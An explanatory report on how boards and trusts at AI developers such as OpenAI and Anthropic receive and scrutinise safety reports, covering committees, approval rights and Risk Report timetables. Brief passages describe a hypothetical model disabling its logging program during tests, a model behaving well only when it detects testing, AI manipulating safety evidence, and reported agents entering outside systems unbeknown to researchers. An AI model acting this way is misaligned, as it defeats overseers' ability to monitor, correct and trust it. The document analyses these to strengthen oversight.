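# How boards of AI developers receive and scrutinise safety and incident reports

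## What is a board for, and why does it depend on management for what it knows?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also deal with incidents, in which a model or safeguard behaves in a way that causes harm or could have caused it. Engineers and managers produce nearly all the information about these tests and incidents. The board of directors has the legal power to overrule those managers, but many directors do not work at the company. AI developers publish some of the rules for how safety information should reach their directors, but very little about what happens in the boardroom.

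### The board and the people around it

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for overseeing a company. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Large companies are generally managed under the board's direction rather than by the board itself. Directors choose a chief executive, who hires and manages the staff, and they monitor the chief executive's performance. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Courts have derived from these a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for major risks and to act on its warnings.

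The chair leads the board and runs its meetings. The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer, who advises both management and directors but usually reports to the chief executive. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose governance principles many countries use as a reference, touches on this difficulty when it says that a general counsel responsible for internal controls should have the same direct line to the board as an internal auditor.

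Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. Under Delaware law, a board can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, but not the power to change the bylaws or to decide matters that the statute reserves for stockholders. A safety committee might therefore be able to stop a release or only give advice, and readers can't tell which from its name.

A body called a "board" can consist entirely of managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, half marks for having a system that reports risk to senior management and the board. In the passage it quotes, G42 promises to report results at least every six months to an executive committee and a "Frontier AI Governance Board", which is made up of four managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the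 general counsel.

An independent director is someone who is not an employee and has no tie judged likely to compromise their judgment. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), published by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists circumstances that count against independence: employment at the company within the last five years, a material business relationship with it within the last three, close family ties to senior staff, more than nine years on the board, and a place in the company's share option scheme. The code covers companies with certain London listings, which may depart from its provisions if they explain why, so for American AI developers it is only a point of comparison. American practice differs particularly on share options, since companies there often pay directors in stock to tie their interests to those of stockholders.

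### Three departures from the ordinary board

Several AI developers have changed this arrangement because they think ordinary boards lean too far towards stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Stockholders still elect the directors, and Anthropic, itself a PBC, acknowledges that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

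A nonprofit parent, such as OpenAI's, is a charity with a mission and no stockholders of its own. It holds controlling rights in the company, and its directors may appoint or remove the company's directors.

Under a trust structure, trustees hold some of those appointment rights without owning the business. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company, but the trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove part of the board. Anthropic describes the trust as a different kind of stockholder.

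None of these forms gives directors or trustees any information. PBC status affects which interests directors may consider, and a nonprofit parent or a trust affects who appoints them. Even a trustee with good motives still starts from a paper that management wrote, and may get it later than the directors.

### Why directors know less than managers

A director from outside management works for the company some days a year, usually alongside another job. The chief executive's team is there all week and can speak directly to the engineer who ran a test. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) recommends that an audit committee meet at least three times a year, which leaves about four months between meetings if they are evenly spaced.

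Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the relationship between a board and its executives as a principal-agent problem. The board is the principal, legally responsible for overseeing risk. The executives are its agents, who do the work, know more about it, and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. They also select most of the evidence that directors use to judge them.

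The law allows directors to depend on management for information. Delaware directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Without a rule like this, few people would agree to sit on a board. But a director who accepts a clearly written but wrong report in good faith has a strong defence afterwards, so the statute gives directors little incentive to check whether a report is right.

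To give boards more sources of information, the OECD recommends that directors from outside management be able to speak to the internal auditor, the head of risk and the company secretary (the official who organises the board's business), and to hire outside advisers at the company's expense. Where a company relies on complex risk models, it says directors should also know the models' possible shortcomings. That last recommendation fits AI testing well, although the OECD's principles address companies in general.

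### Why safety at an AI developer is a harder case

The evidence is technical, and it lacks the settled conventions that let a director who is not an accountant read a balance sheet. Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's own evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do, may mislead. First, the developer may never have tested for the ability in question. Second, a laboratory result may be a poor guide to what happens among real users. Third, the people who run the tests are often the people who built the model, and because they have reasons to want it released quickly, they may play down a worrying result without fully realising it. Schuett notes that this applies mainly to tests during training, since a separate team or an outside organisation may test the finished model before release. Fourth, most tests record what a model does and not why, so a model that behaves well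 only when it detects a test could pass them.

The evidence also goes out of date. Developers keep training a model while they test it and add safeguards up to the last moment, so a finding may concern a version that no longer exists by the time directors meet. The rules also change. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A committee on the FRC's minimum timetable might have met once or twice in that time.

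In the same policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies might gain the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to assess their safety. It recommends that developers treat key evidence as possibly tampered with if such systems come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Directors would then depend on managers who depended on the models being assessed. Anthropic presents this manipulation as a risk to plan for, not as something that has happened.

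### The kinds of report

Six kinds of document or briefing carry safety information, and they differ in who starts them and what they are for.

- A system card accompanies a model's publication and tells the public about its tests, risks and safeguards.
- A periodic risk report, such as Anthropic's Risk Report, assesses the overall danger from a company's models and safeguards at intervals, whether or not a release is due.
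- A pre-release briefing tells overseers what the tests found and what management proposes to do, while the release is still ahead.
- An incident report sets out what went wrong or nearly went wrong, with what consequences.
- A noncompliance report comes from a staff member who believes that the company may have broken its own safety policy.
- An audit report gives the view of people outside the line of management on whether the company's controls work, and so on how far directors can trust the other five.

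Management writes, or at least approves, most of what directors receive under the first four headings. The other two exist largely for that reason.

### One test result on its way to the board

In a hypothetical case, an engineer gives a model 200 simulated office tasks three weeks before a planned release. A logging program records the model's actions, and the model switches it off in 6 of the 200 runs.

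The engineer is the first person who can leave this out. Six strange runs may look like a fault in the test software, and an engineer who thinks so will discard them in good conscience. Suppose instead that the engineer reports them. The head of the evaluation team sensibly asks for a repeat, which takes a week. By then colleagues have retrained the model, and there is time for only 50 runs. The logging program stays on in all of them, and the team head writes that the behaviour "did not recur in the current version".

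That is accurate, but much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the model still switched off the program in 3% of runs, the original rate, a repeat test of 50 independent runs would have about a 22% chance (0.97^50) of missing the problem entirely. A reader needs both sample sizes to work this out, and summaries tend to omit such details.

The head of safety must condense forty tests into two pages for the executives, and gives this one a line. The general counsel reviews the draft for the risk of leaks and lawsuits, and may move the description of how the model disabled the program into a restricted document that only a few executives can open, or advise someone to report it orally instead of in writing. There may be a good reason for either choice, but both leave directors with less to examine.

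Next the draft reaches the chief executive. Under the FRC's guidance, a chief executive should make sure that directors get accurate and timely information, and should give them a balanced account of any disagreement among senior managers. The engineer thought 50 runs were too few, while the head of safety thought they were enough, but the board would not learn this from a paper that gave only a single recommendation. The chief executive can also hold the matter back until the team has "more data", or list it for information when the board should be making a decision.

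The chair and the company secretary then settle the agenda and send out the board papers. The FRC asks that papers arrive early enough for directors to study them. A result that comes in after the papers have gone out must therefore either be sent late, when few directors will read it properly, or wait for the next meeting, by which time the model is on sale. If a safety committee sees the full paper first, its chair may have ten minutes to summarise it for the other directors, so the result is condensed again.

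The full board finally reads, "Testing identified one anomaly in monitoring, which the current version does not show." Nobody has lied, but the summary omits the six runs, the small repeat test and the disagreement about that test, and a director has no obvious reason to ask about any of them. A modest suggestion in the FRC's guidance would help here. For significant decisions, the board paper can describe how managers developed and challenged the proposal before it reached the board, so that directors can judge the process as well as the conclusion. A noncompliance report or an audit report can also help, by reaching directors without passing through every stage of this route.

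### Approval, notification and challenge

If a director does grow uneasy about that sentence, what happens next depends on whether the directors have a right to approve the release or only to be notified of it. Under an approval right, a decision can't take effect until the overseer agrees. An unanswered question therefore holds up the release, which gives managers who want to ship the model a strong reason to answer it. Under a notification right, management tells the overseer about a decision it has already made, and the release goes ahead unless the overseer intervenes. A company's own board can always intervene because it directs the business. It can call a meeting, order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. Trustees or a parent company's directors may have no such power over a single release, and may have to resort to replacing the company's directors, which is slow and drastic.

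One body can hold different rights over different matters, as Anthropic's trust does. Its special stock entitles the trustees to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave them regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute where Schuett works, describes a stronger right. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. As with any approval right, whether refusing the report would also block the release is a separate question.

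Approval can also be a formality. The FRC's list of risk factors for bad decisions includes managers who bring matters to the board "for sign-off rather than debate". Debate differs from sign-off because it involves challenge, which means questioning by directors that tests a claim and could change the decision. "Are we comfortable with the monitoring result?" invites a yes without testing anything. A director could instead ask, "How many runs did the repeat test include, and how often would that many miss the problem?" This tests the claim, and it can also change the decision if the directors hold an approval right and are willing to wait for another 200 runs. If they put the same question to the chief executive a week after the release, it is still a challenge only if they are prepared to have the model withdrawn.

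## Which bodies oversee safety at AI developers, and what can they stop?

Of the large AI developers, OpenAI gives its overseers the clearest published power to stop a release. Under agreements that OpenAI made with two states in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of its nonprofit's board can halt a model that managers want to sell. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of the directors but have no general veto over releases. The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in 2025 left release decisions to managers.

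### OpenAI's committee before the restructuring

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, when it had recently begun training a new model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five original members were technical managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness (OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks), so six of the nine worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

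The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. It was poorly designed as a check on managers, because Altman could help write a recommendation about his own company's processes and then take part in the board's decision on it. Including managers in such a review does have some value, since they know how the tests work.

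OpenAI changed the SSC's membership when the review ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, so neither Altman nor any of the five managers remained.

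The committee's powers also grew. It would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launches, and company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models. It and the full board would oversee launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

From that wording, an outsider could not tell whose view would prevail if the four members wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not, or who would decide that the concerns had been addressed.

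### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's restructuring put the committee's position in question. The company's first proposal for turning its for-profit business into a PBC would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of it. Two state attorneys general had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware charity with assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control.

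The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Delaware announced largely matching commitments the next day. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and it can remove them. Three paragraphs of the California memorandum cover conflicts between safety and commercial interests.

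On safety and security issues, Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI's PBC directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to SSC members' decisions.

A director therefore can't properly support a risky release because a delay would cost the company sales. But the same director could support it because the model would help doctors, or because a rival with weaker safeguards would otherwise release a comparable model first, since both are arguments about humanity's benefit. It would be hard to prove which reason the director acted on. The rule also depends on someone recognising that an issue concerns safety, and a proposal to shorten testing by two weeks could reach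 the board as a scheduling question.

Under the new structure, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, so it has no automatic authority over the PBC, a separate corporation with its own board. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum therefore requires the two corporations to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendment to California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require it to publish either.

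How much power an approval right gives the committee could depend heavily on the contract's details. The PBC might have to ask before every release or only before major ones. The committee might have two days or a month to answer, and its silence might count as consent. With a short deadline and silence counted as consent, an approval right would work much like notification.

Under Paragraph 11, the SSC may demand further safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for particular safeguards. The SSC could hold back the hypothetical model that switched off its logging program, even if that model crossed no threshold.

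The most drastic measure that paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release. It does not mention stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from the company's own staff. The committee's remit includes "model development", so it may well have those powers, but the text does not say so explicitly. A model can also do damage outside an ordinary product launch. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers.

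### How secure are the committee's powers?

California can take OpenAI to court over the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, or a charter amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint PBC directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the nonprofit for their reasonable costs. If the attorney general objects after the review, the state must go to court, because the attorney general has no veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

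The nonprofit must also tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The nonprofit's board could therefore weaken its committee after notifying the state. The board could also give up the special stock that gives the nonprofit control of the PBC, since the memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's directors.

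The nonprofit has its own rights to approve changes to the PBC's stated mission and governance guidelines, the sale of material assets and the creation of most new voting stock, but none of these rights concerns a model. If the SSC's contract failed, the nonprofit would have to stop a release by pressing the PBC's directors or replacing them. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position.

Other groups at OpenAI have safety roles. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, addressed the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council as the bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. The letter shows whom the three researchers thought responsible, but not that all three bodies can stop anything. The California memorandum gives the power to halt a release only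 to the SSC.

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. This arrangement appears to satisfy a promise in the memorandum to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that he does not think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, the other main model of oversight.

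### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic wanted a structure that could commit it to safety while letting investors make a profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), so it left decisions with the company's board and changed who elects the board.

The board has seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out from the company's certificate of incorporation who fills them:

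- Common stockholders elect two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors who hold voting preferred stock elect one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.
- The LTBT elects four. On 7 October 2026 three of them were in place: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

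The evidence that the trust chose Hastings and Narasimhan is more direct than the evidence that it chose Liddell. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes the trust's chair on why the trustees chose Hastings, and Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지* reports that the trust nominated Narasimhan in April 2026. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had appointed him. As loops notes, the trust must have chosen him, because other stockholders had chosen the remaining directors.

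The fourth seat had been empty since May 2026, when Jay Kreps, whom the trust had chosen earlier, resigned. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to loops, the trust held four of seven seats in April 2026 but only three of six a month later, although it still had the right to elect a majority.

The vacancy means the board can tie, in which case the chief executive breaks the tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the trust's three directors wanted to hold back a model and the other three did not, Dario Amodei would decide whether his own company released it. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat, as loops urges.

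### Who are the trustees?

Four of the trust's five seats were filled on 26 October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

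Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* says they consult the company when they do. Only Shah remains from the original five. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. He was still a trustee when Bernanke joined that summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but he had left by late October. This is high turnover for a body that has to judge a fast-moving company from briefings. Stubbs had been a trustee for less than a week when Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares.

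*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the filing, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers partly support this, since unlike Christiano, none of the four built a reputation in AI safety research. But the trust's main job is to choose directors, and experience of running institutions is useful for that. Stubbs may also be better placed than most outsiders to question a test result. He has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI, because models can give different answers to the same question (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*).

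### What can the trust stop?

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They act by electing and removing directors. To stop a release against management's wishes, they would have to hear about it in time, then persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Those directors would need a majority on the board to order a delay or appoint a new chief executive. The release could easily happen before these steps were complete.

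Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to market, and to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. It did not design the trust to intervene in disputes about a single model, and the power to choose directors is better suited to the long-range questions.

The trustees' right to notice of major actions is more immediate. According to loops's account of the certificate, Anthropic must, for example, warn them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. Neither of these is an ordinary release to customers. The trust's joint approval of Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk comes closer to a check on releases, although refusing a report might not block a release.

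Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. No executives sit on the committee. Because it is part of the company that makes the models, it would not need a contract like the SSC's to bind that company. Its power over a release still depends on what the full board has delegated to it, as with any board committee.

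### The planned share offering

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would change who elects the three directors that the trust does not choose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with American regulators before such a sale, became public on 26 October. It provides for a single Class F share, which a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of those three directors. A later version of the prospectus kept this arrangement and the trust's power over the board majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

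Each co-founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the share. If there is no majority, the share follows the split in public stockholders' votes. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three classes of directors with three-year terms, which would make it slower to replace the board through ordinary elections.

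This has an advantage for safety, because public stockholders who wanted faster releases could not elect directors to demand them. The drawback is that outside investors would lose their board seat, and the founders, two of whom run the company, would control the election of every director the trust does not choose.

The trust's control of a majority of the board is meant to make the board more independent, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies can appoint non-independent directors to the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee.

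### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

The most serious criticism of the LTBT is that it may have less power than it appears to. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision it called a "failsafe". The required percentage, which Anthropic did not give, would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

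A failsafe can affect trustees even if nobody uses it, because they may avoid an unpopular decision if they expect stockholders to strip them of their powers for it. The strength of this pressure depends on who can vote and how many votes they need. The trust agreement should specify both, but it was still unpublished on 7 October 2026.

As loops reads the certificate of incorporation, it does not let other stockholders override the trust, because converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any failsafe allowing them to do so would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. The trust also seems to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops says might restrict which directors it can choose.

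Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the S-1 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is one commentator's reading of a long legal document, though the filing does create a separate class of stock for employees, with votes on certain limited matters. If he is right, the people who can together overrule the trust mostly work at the company it oversees.

Employees might not side with management, though. Korbak and his co-authors mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so staff at AI companies do sometimes organise around the speed of development. But many of them also own shares and would lose money if a long delay reduced their company's value.

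Anthropic has a reasonable case for some kind of failsafe. It called the trust an experiment and did not want to make a mistaken design permanent. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and it made the failsafe harder to use as the trust's power grew. According to Anthropic's filing, Amazon and Google hold stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, which answers one suspicion about outside influence. If the trust's special share ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

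Those replies make a takeover by the big technology investors less likely, but they don't establish how free the trustees are to oppose the founders, which matters most if managers and trustees disagree about a dangerous model. OpenAI's structure has the weakness that its nonprofit's directors can give up control themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to worry about others taking it from them.

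### Companies where managers decide

Other large developers have used a simpler arrangement, in which managers approve releases and the board has its usual power to intervene. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities. A board committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies more generally. Under the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from the same month, the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold goes to internal councils for approval, including the AGI Safety Council.

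Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, require more safeguards or ask for more tests. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies on individual "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

These councils and officers can be a real obstacle to a product team, and they may understand the tests better than a committee of outside directors would. But they work for the chief executive, as do the four managers on G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board", so they are a weak check on a chief executive who is determined to release a model.

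| Body | Who appoints it | Do executives sit on it? | Approval or notification | What it can stop | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board | None named since September 2024 | Approval, under a contract | A release, even one that risk thresholds permit | California Attorney General, October 2025 |
| Board of OpenAI's PBC | The nonprofit's board | A minority may | Directs the company | Any company decision | California Attorney General, October 2025 |
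| California's attorney general | Voters | No | Advance notice of changes to control, mission and the SSC's authority | Nothing directly; can go to court | California Attorney General, October 2025 |
| Anthropic's board | The LTBT for four seats, other stockholders for three | Yes, the chief executive and president | Directs the company | Any company decision | loops, October 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board | No | Unclear | Unclear | The Standard, October 2026 |
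| Anthropic's LTBT | Existing trustees | No | Notice of some major actions; joint approval of some Risk Reports | No release directly; can replace most directors | Anthropic, 2023; GovAI, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Management | Yes | Approval | A response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 |
| Microsoft's executive officers or delegates | Management | Yes | Approval | Deployment of a model with dangerous capabilities | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 |
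| Meta's leadership team | Management | Yes | Approval | A release | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 |

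## What safety reports do directors receive before and after a release?

Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive the company's main risk assessment after the chief executive has decided what to do about it. OpenAI has promised to brief its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on major models while the committee can still delay them. Neither company appears to have publicly promised to give its directors a full written assessment of every model before releasing it.

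### How a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out four ordinary steps for a Risk Report.

1. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may revise it in response, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
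3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what follows for the company's plans to develop or deploy models.
4. They "promptly" share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

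The fourth step notifies directors and trustees without asking for their approval, but they receive more than the recommendation itself. If the engineer in the earlier hypothetical case objected during the second step that 50 repeat runs were too few, the objection should reach directors along with the report. Comments from outsiders might not, because the chief executive and RSO receive any that are available but have to pass on only the internal feedback.

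Anthropic's board can still reverse the decision. The chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, so directors who wanted to see an assessment before each release could press for that in the next version. The trustees can't refuse the report under the ordinary procedure.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. For example, managers might argue that withholding a model that could help criminals break into computer networks would barely make anyone safer, because several rivals already sell similarly dangerous models.

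A company that wants to sell a model can nearly always cite a rival as justification. Managers who would gain from the sale are badly placed to judge how much weight that justification deserves, which is a good reason to involve directors and trustees.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, and justifies going ahead even partly by marginal risk, the report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

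An argument about rivals can therefore matter enough to need this extra analysis but not enough to need approval. The policy contains no test for telling the two cases apart, and the RSO makes the judgement calls about interpreting it. So the RSO, one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the directors and trustees, may determine whether they get a vote. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask who ensures that the company gets these approvals before it proceeds, and how managers, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

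The approval could also come too late to prevent a release. If Anthropic released a model between reports, the board and the trust might not vote on the company's reasoning until months later. A strict reading of the policy could require Anthropic to get a Risk Report approved before any release that depended on marginal risk, but the policy's timetable doesn't mention such a report.

### How often the reports come

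Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule not tied to releases. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It includes every model available to the public. It also has to include a model that only staff use if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report.

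Anthropic introduced coverage dates in version 3.4 so that drafters wouldn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. This should make the reports more thorough. In 2024 the company had lengthened a three-month testing cycle for a similar reason, after finding that frequent tests left its teams too little time for comprehensive ones.

Separate analyses of individual models fill some of the gaps. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

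Directors can read these analyses like anyone else. But the four-step procedure covers only Risk Reports, so Anthropic has not promised to send directors its staff's criticisms of a separate analysis.

### A release between two reports

The company and dates in this calendar are imaginary, but the company follows version 3.4. Its new model, M, is better than its predecessor, though not by enough to require a separate analysis.

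| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the policy ensures that outside directors and trustees know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Coverage date of the spring Risk Report | The contents of the previous report |
| 22 March | The chief executive and RSO approve the spring report and share it | The risks of models in use on 1 March, and the decision about them |
| 31 March | The company publishes the spring report | Nothing new |
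| 12 April | Staff start using M | Nothing about M |
| 5 May | The trustees have a regular briefing | Trustees may hear about M's tests; directors may not |
| 20 May | The RSO approves M's release | Nothing new |
| 1 June | The company releases M with a system card | Whatever the public can read |
| 1 September | Coverage date of the autumn Risk Report | Nothing new |
| 25 September | The chief executive and RSO approve the autumn report and share it | The first full assessment of M, with colleagues' criticisms |
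| 30 September | The company publishes the autumn report | Nothing new |

The first Risk Report that covers M reaches directors 116 days after M's release. A director who asks how many times the engineers repeated the logging test can still get M withdrawn or restricted, but by then customers have used it all summer and may have built products on it. If staff start using a more powerful successor on 10 September, this autumn report also doesn't have to mention that model.

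The trustees may be better informed than the directors in May. Anthropic promises to brief the trust regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, but does not say how often. The policy contains no similar promise to the board, perhaps because Anthropic assumes that directors will hear these things in the ordinary course of business. The chief executive and president, who are both directors, certainly will. The other directors depend on what those two or their staff tell them.

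If M were a bigger advance, directors would hear about it sooner. Suppose the company determined on 20 April that internal use of M posed significantly greater risks than any model it had publicly analysed. It would have to publish an analysis within 30 days, by 20 May, 12 days before the release. But because the 30 days run from the determination rather than from when staff start using the model, a slow decision by managers would delay the analysis.

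### What happened between August and November 2026

Anthropic's actual timetable in 2026 left a similar gap. Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives 15 July as the coverage date of that summer's report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The earliest dated news story about it among the sources used here, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), appeared on 14 August, 30 days later. Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates the release of two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, 117 days after the coverage date. On a cycle of three to six months, the next report might not appear until February 2027.

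A director who relied on the August report alone would also have missed a change in one of its main judgements. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but not doubled its speed. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, compares two versions of the company's share prospectus. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and on 10 November it wrote that the threshold should count as met. If its next Risk Report covers models past that threshold and has significant redactions, the policy will require an outside review.

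Anthropic's directors probably had other sources. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review of models before internal deployment, the stage M reached in April. Sharma, citing the company's share filing, writes that a group called the Frontier Red Team also analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers before each release, and that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold the model because of the results. It is not public whether the board's safety and risk committee sees the team's findings before each release or hears a summary some weeks later.

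Sharma argues that the company should record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release. He thinks a chief executive should not be able to "proceed first and explain later". Anthropic's ordinary procedure only requires the two officers to explain their decision to the board promptly after making it.

### The earlier policy

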